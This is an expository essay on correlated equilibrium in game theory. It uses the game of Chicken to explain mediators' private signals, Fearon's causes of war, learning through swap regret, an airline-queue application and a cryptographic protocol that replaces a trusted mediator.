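# Correlated equilibrium and information disclosure as routes to cooperation in games

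## Games, equilibrium and three obstacles to cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. An early finding was that players who pursue their own interest and reason without error can still reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. Game theorists have proposed several arrangements that let players reach the better outcome while still pursuing their own interest. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on a shared random signal. With information disclosure, players reveal private information in a way the others can believe. In program equilibrium, a newer proposal, players hand their decisions to computer programs that read each other's code. Players miss good outcomes for different reasons, so these arrangements are not interchangeable.

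### Two games that differ in one cell

A game in table form consists of the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason, so a generous player's payoffs already reflect their generosity. In both games below, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

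**Chicken**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | −1, −1 |

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Cooperating means swerving, and if neither swerves they crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are two accomplices in separate cells, and defecting means confessing and testifying against the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

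A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. In Chicken, the best response to cooperation is to defect (3 against 2), and the best response to defection is to cooperate (0 against −1). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to both cooperation (3 against 2) and defection (1 against 0). An action is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the others do. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Chicken has no dominant action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each prisoner needs to know only their own payoffs and can ignore what the other wants or whether the other is rational, whereas a driver in Chicken has to predict what the other driver will do.

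Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the field its central definition. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If $s_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone else and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff, the condition is

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player picks among actions with fixed probabilities. With mixing allowed, Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. His proof uses a continuous rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any action that would do better than the current mix. By a theorem of Brouwer's, some point stays put under such a rule, and at that point no player has anything better to shift towards.

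No equilibrium can include an action that some alternative beats whatever the other player does, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver cooperates and the other defects. The third is mixed. If the other driver cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating yields $2q$ on average and defecting yields $3q - (1-q) = 4q - 1$. The two are equal at $q = 1/2$, so if both drivers choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by choosing differently. Each then expects a payoff of 1, and they crash a quarter of the time.

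An outcome is efficient when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. In both tables, mutual defection is the only inefficient cell. It is also the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 1 when both could have had 2. Chicken's two lopsided equilibria are efficient, although the driver who swerves does badly, but reaching either one is difficult. Coin-tossing is the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, and it gives each of them half of what they would get from mutual cooperation.

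### When players do not know each other's payoffs

So far both players have known the whole table, but often they don't. Such games were hard to model because if one player is unsure of the other's payoffs, the outcome depends on each player's beliefs about the other's payoffs, their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before play begins. The lottery gives each player a type, which is what that player privately knows that affects payoffs, such as costs, strength or the value of a prize. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery, which game theorists now call the common prior. Each player forms beliefs about the others by updating the common prior on their own type.

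A strategy in such a game is a plan $s_i$ that names an action for each type the player might turn out to be. The plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every type $t_i$, the planned action $s_i(t_i)$ is the choice of $a_i$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\; u_i\big(a_i, s_{-i}(t_{-i}); t_i, t_{-i}\big),$$

the payoff averaged over the types the others might have.

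A small example, from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, has a firm deciding whether to hire a worker whose ability only the worker knows. If the firm does not hire, both get 0. If it does, the payoffs (firm first) are these:

| | Works | Shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Able worker** | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Less able worker** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |

Once hired, an able worker prefers to work and a less able one prefers to shirk. If the worker is able with probability 3/4, hiring gives the firm an average of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/2, more than the 0 from not hiring, so "hire; work if able, shirk if not" is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If the probability is only 1/4, the average falls to −1/2. The firm then hires no one, even though hiring an able worker would give the firm 1 and the worker 2.

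### Why rational players miss better outcomes

The best-known account of such failures comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when both know beforehand that war is costly. Both should prefer a settlement that gives each side what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction. Take two states that can split 100 dollars by agreement or pay 20 dollars each to fight, with an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better for both. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, with state A winning with probability $p$ and war costing the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. If neither side has a taste for gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$. That range always exists, so an explanation of war has to show why the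 two sides fail to settle inside it.

Fearon concluded that "essentially just two mechanisms" could do this between fully rational states, and one of them is private information. If each state is certain of victory, each values war at 80 dollars and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon follows Harsanyi in holding that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate, so the states must disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. Telling each other wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each has a reason to lie. If A demanded less whenever B announced that it was ready to fight, B would announce it whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. The able job-seeker has the same problem, since the less able one gains 2 by making the same claim.

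Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Japanese leaders had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and put their chances of winning at about even, while the Russians expected to win easily. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have spoiled the plan.

The other mechanism, inability to commit, can prevent cooperation even when neither side has private information. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeating the game does not help, because a gunslinger who has been shot cannot retaliate in a later round. States face the same problem when there is an advantage to striking first. If A wins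 with probability $p_f$ when it attacks and $p_s$ when it defends, no peace can hold without outside enforcement once $p_f - p_s$ exceeds $c_A + c_B$. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often that large, and thinks it more plausible that it narrows the range of workable settlements and so makes other causes of war worse. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a pure case of this commitment problem. It is also half of the problem in the hiring game, where a less able worker who worked would bring each side 1 instead of 0, but does better by shirking once hired.

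Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but found them a weaker explanation for conflict because states can pay each other, link issues or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems. In an example from Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but after the draw the loser would have no reason to hand it over unless something bound it to the result.

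Clifton, who asks when highly capable AI systems would fight each other, keeps Fearon's two mechanisms and adds miscoordination. Fearon assumes that states will find an efficient equilibrium where one exists. Clifton assumes only that each player maximises expected payoff given their beliefs, which does not guarantee that the players are in equilibrium. In his example, Chicken, with the payoffs above, a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.6 expects 1.2 from swerving and 1.4 from driving on. If both drivers think this, both drive on and get −1, even though neither has miscalculated, hidden anything or broken a promise.

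Fearon dismissed coordination as a problem that communication would easily solve. This is fairly convincing for the stag hunt, the game he was discussing, because both players want the same equilibrium and only need to be sure of each other. It is less convincing for Chicken, where each driver wants the equilibrium in which the other swerves and so has good reason to announce "I will not swerve". One of Nash's examples was a related game, with payoffs of 1 and 2 to the players in one equilibrium and 2 and 1 in another. His theory did not determine which of these the players would reach, and he could add only that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them.

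Players can also settle into a worse equilibrium when a better one exists. When the worker in the hiring game is able with probability 3/4, the game has a second equilibrium in which the firm does not hire and both types of worker plan to shirk. The firm would lose 1/4 on average by hiring, and a worker who is never hired loses nothing by planning to shirk.

The remedy for miscoordination is a signal from a mediator, a trusted third party that privately recommends an action to each player. A scheme of such recommendations is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. Recommendations do not help when players have a dominant action, because they will take that action whatever they hear. Players who cannot commit need a binding mechanism, either programs that read each other's code or a mediator that acts for the players who delegate to it. The remedy for private information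 is verifiable disclosure, in which a player may stay silent but cannot fake what it reveals.

Removing one obstacle to cooperation can make another worse. Clifton warns that players who are good at making binding commitments may commit to incompatible demands, because each must choose a commitment while unsure of the other's. In Chicken, for example, both drivers could lock their steering wheels.

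### Two senses of "robust"

Cooperation can be robust in two senses. It can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone, and it can survive when the counterpart is built differently from what was expected. An arrangement can have the first property without the second. Chicken has two stable equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other defects by going straight, but if the drivers follow different equilibria, both may go straight and crash. Nash called a game "solvable" only if players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition trivially because it has only one equilibrium, but Chicken does not.

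The same gap appears when players submit programs to play for them. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 1. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but a brittle one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs, one in C++ and one in Python, that defect against each other even though they implement the same idea.

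Oesterheld then studied four programs that do not depend on matching text. Three search for logical proofs about how the opponent will behave, and the fourth usually runs the opponent's program and copies its move. He showed that every pairing of the four cooperates and is a Nash equilibrium, provided that two numerical settings are compatible. None of the four achieves mutual cooperation with the program that looks for an exact copy. The result covers four known designs in one game, all written to cooperate, and strangers might submit much more varied programs.

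## A private signal in the game of Chicken

The two drivers in Chicken could watch a single coin toss instead of tossing separate coins, and agree that the row driver swerves on heads and the column driver on tails. They would then never crash, and each driver's expected payoff would be 3/2 rather than 1. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Aumann (1974) asked what players can achieve by acting on random events that need not be independent and that each player may see only in part. Some of these arrangements give the players higher payoffs than any shared coin can.

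### Recommendations that players want to follow

In Chicken, a device can draw one of the letters A, B and C with equal probability, telling the row driver only whether the letter is A and the column driver only whether it is C. Each driver defects on their own letter and otherwise cooperates by swerving, so both swerve on B. Aumann used this device in a game with three actions per player. In that game, it gave each player a payoff of 5, while the best Nash equilibrium gave each 14/3, according to Forges and Ray (2024) in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a retrospective that shares its title with Aumann's paper.

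It is simpler to think of the device as a mediator that only recommends. The mediator draws a combination of actions $a$ from a probability distribution $\mu$ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player $i$ their own part, $a_i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$. This is the obedience inequality. Dividing it by the total probability of $a_i$ gives a comparison of expected payoffs: a player who hears $a_i$, and who expects the others to obey, cannot expect to gain by playing $a_i'$ instead.

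A mediator can reproduce the results of any other device by recommending an action to each player. If a driver is content to cooperate after each of several observations, the driver is also content to cooperate after learning only that one of them occurred, because cooperating is at least as good as the alternative whichever one it was. The mediator can therefore replace whatever a player observes with the action the player would have taken. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, adopted this simpler definition, in which players observe only their recommended actions, and thanked Lloyd Shapley for making the equivalence clear to him.

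A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent, so by Nash's theorem every finite game has a correlated equilibrium.

### The best signal for Chicken

Let the mediator draw mutual cooperation with probability $p$, each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability $q$, and mutual defection with the remaining probability $r = 1 - p - 2q$. Let $d$ be the payoff of mutual defection, which is −1 in Chicken. When a driver hears "cooperate", the odds that the other driver also heard "cooperate" are $p$ to $q$. With these weights, obeying yields $2p$ and defecting yields $3p + dq$. The driver obeys only if

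$$2p \ge 3p + dq, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \le -d\,q.$$

A driver who hears "cooperate" and disobeys gains 1 if the other driver swerves and loses $-d$ if the other drives on. The mediator can therefore recommend mutual cooperation only so often before the expected gain from disobeying exceeds the expected loss from a crash. A driver who hears "defect" obeys if $3q + dr \ge 2q$, or $q \ge -d\,r$, which always holds if the mediator never recommends a crash.

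With $d = -1$, the first condition becomes $p \le q$. Recommending a crash only lowers payoffs, so the mediator should set $r = 0$. Each driver's expected payoff is then $2p + 3q$, which equals $2 - q$ because $p + 2q = 1$. The mediator should make $q$ as small as the condition permits, which gives $p = q = 1/3$ and a payoff of 5/3 each. Bleiler's *A Formalism for Quantum Games and an Application* (2018) uses the same payoff table and gets the same three figures for separate coins, a public coin and a private signal.

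| Arrangement | Both cooperate | Exactly one cooperates | Both defect | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coins | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| One public coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/2 |
| Best private signal | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Certain cooperation (not an equilibrium) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Favouring one driver would not raise the total payoff. If the mediator averages any lopsided distribution that satisfies the inequalities with its mirror image, the result is a symmetric distribution that also satisfies them and has the same total.

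No signal can guarantee mutual cooperation, because setting $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ would require 1 to be no greater than 0. This holds however bad the crash is, since a driver who is sure that the other will swerve can drive on without risking a crash. A worse crash does bring each driver's best expected payoff closer to 2. For any negative $d$, the best signal has $q = 1/(2-d)$. If $d = -10$, the mediator can recommend mutual cooperation five times out of six, and each driver's expected payoff is about 1.92. At $d = 0$ the best signal is the public coin, and at $d = 1$, which turns the game into the Prisoner's Dilemma, the inequality rules out any cooperation.

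The private signal's advantage over a public coin also depends on mutual cooperation having a higher total payoff than a one-sided outcome. In this table the totals are 4 and 3. Forges and Ray describe a version of Chicken in which mutual cooperation pays each player 14 and the one-sided outcomes pay 17 and 11. Both totals are 28, so a public coin does as well as any private signal.

### What the drivers must not see

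At $p = q = 1/3$, a driver who hears "cooperate" thinks it equally likely that the other driver heard "cooperate" or "defect". Obeying then yields 1 on average, and so does defecting (half of 3, minus half of 1). The driver therefore has no reason to disobey, but only because they don't know what the other driver heard.

Suppose the mediator announced the whole draw to both drivers. On hearing that both should cooperate, each would drive on to get 3 instead of 2, and they would crash. After any public announcement the drivers are back in the original game with the same information, so their only stable option is to play one of its Nash equilibria. Public signals can therefore achieve only averages of Nash equilibria. In Chicken the three equilibria have total payoffs of 3, 3 and 2, so no public signal can give both drivers more than 3/2.

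The drivers' combined payoff also falls if only one of them sees the whole draw. Suppose the row driver sees it and the column driver knows this. The row driver will defect whenever the column driver is told to cooperate, and the column driver still does best to obey, since swerving is better than crashing. The row driver's expected payoff is then 2 and the column driver's is 1, so their total falls from 10/3 to 3. A mediator who sends such signals must therefore be able to keep each player's signal secret from the other, unless the players generate the signals themselves with a cryptographic protocol.

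Even the wording of a recommendation can reveal too much. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026), which derives correlated equilibrium from a short list of requirements, points out that the concept does not always treat two actions with identical payoffs as interchangeable. In Chicken, for example, swerving left and swerving right might be equally good. If the mediator told drivers to swerve left when both were to swerve, and right when only one was, a driver who heard "left" would know that the other driver was also being told to swerve, and would drive straight instead.

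### Accepting the advice before hearing it

Players can sometimes do better by agreeing to follow the mediator before they know what it will recommend. *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (Babichenko, 2018) distinguishes correlated from coarse correlated equilibrium by when players decide whether to follow the recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, each player decides after seeing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must choose in advance between following the recommendation, whatever it turns out to be, and playing some fixed action.

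Forges and Ray give an example, due to Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, in which this matters:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. A device that picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability gives each player 4 on average. If the column player follows the device, a row player who refuses it gets at most 8/3 on average from any fixed action. The same is true with the roles reversed, so both accept. But a row player who accepts and is then told to play Bottom knows that the column player will play Right, and would want to switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2. The device therefore works only if something holds players to their acceptance.

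This kind of commitment makes no difference in Chicken. A driver who refuses the signal and always defects acts differently only when the recommendation is "cooperate", so deciding before seeing the recommendation requires the same comparison as deciding after. The two concepts coincide in every game where each player has two actions.

### Rational players without a mediator

Aumann went much further in his 1987 paper, claiming that rational players will be in a correlated equilibrium even if nobody sends them signals. He was dissatisfied with the usual case for Nash equilibrium. Each player would play their part only if they believed that the other would, so the argument looked circular.

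His model has a set of possible states of the world, each describing everything that any player might be unsure of, including what every player does. Players have information that narrows down the state, and they know their own actions. He assumes that in every state each player picks an action that maximises their expected payoff given their information, and that everyone's beliefs come from updating one common prior, as in Harsanyi's lottery over types. The theorem is that the probabilities the prior gives to the combinations of actions then form a correlated equilibrium.

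The proof averages over all the situations in which the row driver cooperates. In each of them, cooperating is at least as good as defecting, given what the driver knows there, so it is also at least as good on average, weighted by the prior. This is the obedience inequality. The converse also holds, since any correlated equilibrium fits the model if each player's only information is their recommendation. Players in this model need not randomize. Each takes a definite action, and the probabilities describe other people's uncertainty about it.

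In Chicken, the theorem limits how often the drivers can crash. With $d = -1$, the condition for a driver who defects is $q \ge r$, so a crash can be no more likely than either one-sided outcome and can happen at most a third of the time. Clifton's two drivers, who each give the other a 0.6 chance of swerving and both drive on, could share a prior if this happened only occasionally, but not if it happened every time. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, however. The distribution that gives a third each to the crash and the two one-sided outcomes is also a correlated equilibrium, and it pays each driver only 2/3, less than they would get by flipping separate coins.

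Critics have mostly objected to the common prior. Aumann defended it by the principle that rational people with the same information agree, which Fearon later applied to war. He argued that one can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one's tastes should be. He also showed that little remains of the theory without the assumption. In one of his zero-sum examples, the obvious solution is for the row player to win 1, but with different priors, both players can be rational while each expects to win 3.

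Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that the model can be read in two ways and that neither supports the claim. If the model only describes what the players now believe about each other, there was never an earlier stage at which they shared a prior, and an assumption about that stage has no clear meaning. If the earlier stage was real, the players must once have assigned probabilities to their own future choices. Gul considers this problematic and the whole reading un-Bayesian. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, addressed the first difficulty by characterising local versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, had already derived correlated equilibrium from a weaker assumption, by extending to games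 the principle that rational people leave no opportunity for arbitrage.

Without such an assumption, common knowledge of rationality implies only what Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, call correlated rationalizability. Roughly, each player chooses a best response to some belief about others who are doing the same. This rules out no outcome in Chicken, because each action is a best response to the other, so even a crash every time is possible. Gul's objection is therefore a serious one to the claim that rationality alone leads to correlated equilibrium. It matters much less when there is a mediator, since the players can take their shared probabilities from the odds the mediator announces.

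### Calculation and learning

A mediator who knows the payoffs can find the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of the cells. Chicken has four cells and four obedience inequalities, one for each recommendation to each driver, and the probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the computing time grows manageably with the size of the table.

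A Nash equilibrium is harder to compute because players randomise independently. The probability of each cell in the payoff table must be the product of the players' separate probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that no polynomial-time method is known for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The problem is PPAD-complete, and computer scientists generally stop looking for an efficient method after a result of that kind. Deciding whether some Nash equilibrium has a total payoff above a given threshold is NP-complete, whereas a linear program can answer the same question for correlated equilibria.

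The mediator's list of possible recommendations can also be short. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) considers two players with $N$ actions each, who obey if disobeying would gain them at most $\varepsilon$. A list on the order of $\log^2 N/\varepsilon^4$ action pairs is always enough, and in the worst case a list of smaller order is not. For large $N$, this is far fewer than the $N^2$ pairs in the table.

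Players who meet many times can reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator by tracking their regrets. Suppose a driver cooperated in 50 past rounds, and the other driver cooperated in 30 of those and defected in 20. The driver earned 60 in those rounds and would have earned 90 − 20 = 70 by defecting in all of them, so the regret for cooperating is 10. Swap regret adds up these missed gains over all of a player's actions, allowing a different replacement for each action. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1997 work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, and credits Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour with efficient methods for keeping this regret low.

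When the frequencies of past play replace $\mu$ in the obedience inequalities, a player's average swap regret is the total amount by which that player's inequalities fail. If this regret shrinks to zero for every player, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. Ordinary regret compares past payoffs only with those of a single fixed action. If only ordinary regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies approach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. Low ordinary regret also leaves a learner open to manipulation by a strategic opponent, which low swap regret prevents.

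Learning does not determine which correlated equilibrium players reach. If the same driver swerves every day, neither driver has any regret, so they have no reason to move towards a payoff of 5/3 each. A mediator can choose the equilibrium, even for players who will meet only once.

### How much correlation can add

The private signal raises the total payoff in Chicken from 3, the highest in any Nash equilibrium, to 10/3. In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) asked how large such gains can be in general. Their mediation value is the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in any Nash equilibrium. Their enforcement value is the highest total in the payoff table divided by the highest total in any correlated equilibrium. It measures how much is lost because a mediator can only recommend actions.

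They proved that the mediation value is at most 4/3 when two players have two actions each. Versions of Chicken come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose each driver gets $x - 1$ if both swerve and 0 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets $x$. The mediation value is then $4x/(3x+3)$, which is 10/9 at $x = 5$ and approaches 4/3 as $x$ grows. If one of the two players has a third action, or if there is a third player, correlation can multiply the total payoff by any factor. They also used a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that the enforcement value has no upper limit even in two-by-two games.

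These ratios make sense only if no payoff is negative, so they do not apply to Chicken with a crash payoff of −1. Adding 1 to every payoff fixes this without changing anyone's incentives, but it also changes the ratio from 10/9 to 16/15, so the ratio depends partly on where zero is set.

The unlimited gains are also extreme cases, and in many familiar games correlation helps little or not at all. Forges and Ray list several in which it cannot improve on Nash equilibrium, including two-player games of pure conflict and a standard model of firms choosing how much to produce. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) reports that the mediation value is at most 1.015 in congestion games where delay rises linearly with the number of users. In games with more than three players where every outcome is a ranking of the players, it can be as high as the number of players minus one.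 The paper also reports that the worst correlated equilibrium can be worse than the worst Nash equilibrium by an unlimited factor, so it matters a great deal who picks the signal.

### Airline queues and uncertain payoffs

Airports are a natural place to try this, because a controller often has authority over some decisions but not others. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) studies a system in which the controller limits how many aircraft each airline may push back from its gates, and the airline decides which ones. Each airline cares about its own delays and gives more weight to larger aircraft, while the controller wants to reduce total delay. The paper proposes that the controller privately recommend particular aircraft to each airline, drawing the recommendations from a distribution that makes it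 worthwhile to comply.

In a simulated hour of traffic with two runways and five airlines, the recommendations cut accumulated delay costs by roughly 6 to 7 per cent compared with first come, first served, across different levels of uncertainty about the airlines' costs. The reduction reached up to 8.9 per cent when the controller knew those costs exactly. Because the comparison was with a queueing rule, these figures do not measure how much correlation improves on a well-chosen Nash equilibrium.

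Computation was the main obstacle, because each additional aircraft doubles the number of joint actions. With nine aircraft, the full linear program took longer than the four minutes available for each decision. A faster method that used only averages of Nash equilibria in which no one randomises stayed within the time limit but did somewhat worse than the full calculation. In Chicken, this method would produce the public coin and miss the extra gain from a private signal.

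The controller also has to rely on estimates of the airlines' costs. In Chicken, the best private signal leaves a driver who hears "cooperate" exactly indifferent between obeying and driving on, so the driver will disobey if the mediator has even slightly underestimated the appeal of driving on. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) deals with this by requiring each obedience inequality to hold with at least a chosen probability $\alpha$. If the error in a player's estimated gain from disobeying is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, obeying must look better by a margin of $m = \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\sigma$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The problem is still a linear program.

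In Chicken, the condition for a driver who hears "cooperate" changes from $q - p \ge 0$ to $q - p \ge m(p+q)$, and each driver's best expected payoff becomes $(5+m)/(3+m)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the margin $m$ is about 0.32. The mediator can then recommend mutual cooperation only 20 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent, and each driver's expected payoff falls from 1.67 to 1.60. When $m$ reaches 1, the mediator can no longer recommend mutual cooperation, and only the public coin is left.

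This caution helped in their simulation, in which three queues of aircraft competed for two landing sites. At intermediate levels of $\alpha$, the players' actual costs were 30 to 35 per cent lower than when the coordinator ignored its uncertainty, because players disobeyed less often. At very high levels, costs rose again because the stricter inequalities ruled out too many of the better distributions.

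## Replacing the trusted sender of signals with a cryptographic protocol

Someone has to draw the recommendations in Chicken, and the drivers may not know anyone they both trust to do it. A dishonest mediator could favour one driver, or tell one what the other has heard. The drivers can reach the 3/2 outcome without a mediator by using any event with roughly even odds that both can see and neither can influence, such as tomorrow's weather. But the 5/3 outcome depends on private recommendations, which a public event cannot provide.

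Two drivers cannot achieve this through ordinary conversation either. However long they exchange messages and toss private coins, they end up with the same transcript. Given that transcript, what one driver has kept private is no evidence about what the other has kept private. They therefore choose their actions independently and can only play a Nash equilibrium selected by the transcript, so conversation does no better than a public signal.

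Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, avoided this limit by assuming that the players have limited computing power. The transcript can then contain encrypted messages that both players hold but only one can read.

### A shuffled list

The drivers start from a list of the three action pairs, with the row driver's action first: (cooperate, cooperate), (cooperate, defect) and (defect, cooperate). The row driver has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key for decrypting. The encryption method must let anyone disguise an encrypted entry without being able to read it, either by re-encrypting the same content so that it looks new or by adding a number to the hidden content. Several standard methods allow this.

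1. The row driver shuffles the list, encrypts all six entries separately and sends the three encrypted pairs to the column driver.
2. The column driver picks one pair at random, re-encrypts its first entry, adds a secret random number to its second entry, and sends both back.
3. The row driver decrypts the first entry, which is the row driver's own recommendation. Decrypting the second gives only the sum of the column driver's recommendation and the secret number. The row driver returns this sum.
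4. The column driver subtracts the secret number and reads the other recommendation.

For example, let 0 mean "cooperate" and 1 mean "defect", and let addition be modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The shuffled list is (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), and the column driver picks the third pair and the secret number 1. The row driver first decrypts 0, meaning "cooperate", and then 1 + 1 = 0. This second number was equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the column driver's recommendation was. The row driver sends it back, and the column driver subtracts 1 to get 1, meaning "defect". The row driver still thinks the column driver is equally likely to cooperate or defect, just as if a mediator had sent the recommendation.

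The shuffle prevents the column driver from knowing which pair they picked, and the re-encryption prevents the row driver from recognising the entry that comes back. Repeating pairs in the list gives them unequal probabilities. If a crash has a payoff of −10, for example, the best signal needs a list of twelve pairs, ten of them mutual cooperation.

These four steps are enough if the drivers follow instructions, even if they try to learn more than they should. But a dishonest row driver could encrypt three copies of (defect, cooperate), and a dishonest column driver could ignore the list and send back a freshly encrypted "cooperate". Dodis and colleagues therefore added zero-knowledge proofs, which let one driver convince the other that a statement is true without revealing why. The row driver proves that the encrypted list is a shuffle of the agreed one, and the column driver proves that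 the returned entry came from that list.

In the last step, the row driver now reveals the second entries of all three pairs, with the random numbers used to encrypt them, so the column driver can check the entry they picked. Two of the three entries are "cooperate", so a column driver who picked one of them still cannot tell which pair it belongs to. The protocol needs only five messages.

### Stopping early

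The row driver learns their recommendation first and could stop the protocol before the column driver learns anything. Cryptographers regard this as a serious problem because their theory has no payoffs to deter it. In a game, both players still have to act after the protocol stops, so the player who was cut off can respond.

In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, if one player quits, the other holds them to their minmax payoff, the lowest that an opponent can force on them. In Chicken, the remaining driver drives on, so the quitter gets 0 by swerving or −1 by not swerving. Obeying would have yielded 1 on average after "cooperate" and 3 after "defect", so quitting leaves the player worse off. A player never gains by quitting in any two-player game, because obeying a recommendation gives the best payoff available against some mixture of the opponent's actions. That is at least as high as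 the minmax payoff, which is the best available against the most damaging mixture.

It is less clear that the deserted player would carry out the punishment. In some games punishing also hurts the punisher, and Nash equilibrium permits threats that nobody would carry out, because in equilibrium nobody tests them. Dodis and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. The usual remedy is to require that each player's strategy be optimal at every point in the game, but encryption makes this impossible, because for any particular exchange of messages, some program happens to have the right secret key written into it and would do better. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, proposed a weaker test, which rules out only those threats that the other player could profit from defying. They gave a protocol that passes this test, but only for averages of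 Nash equilibria, so in Chicken it could replace the coin but not the private signal.

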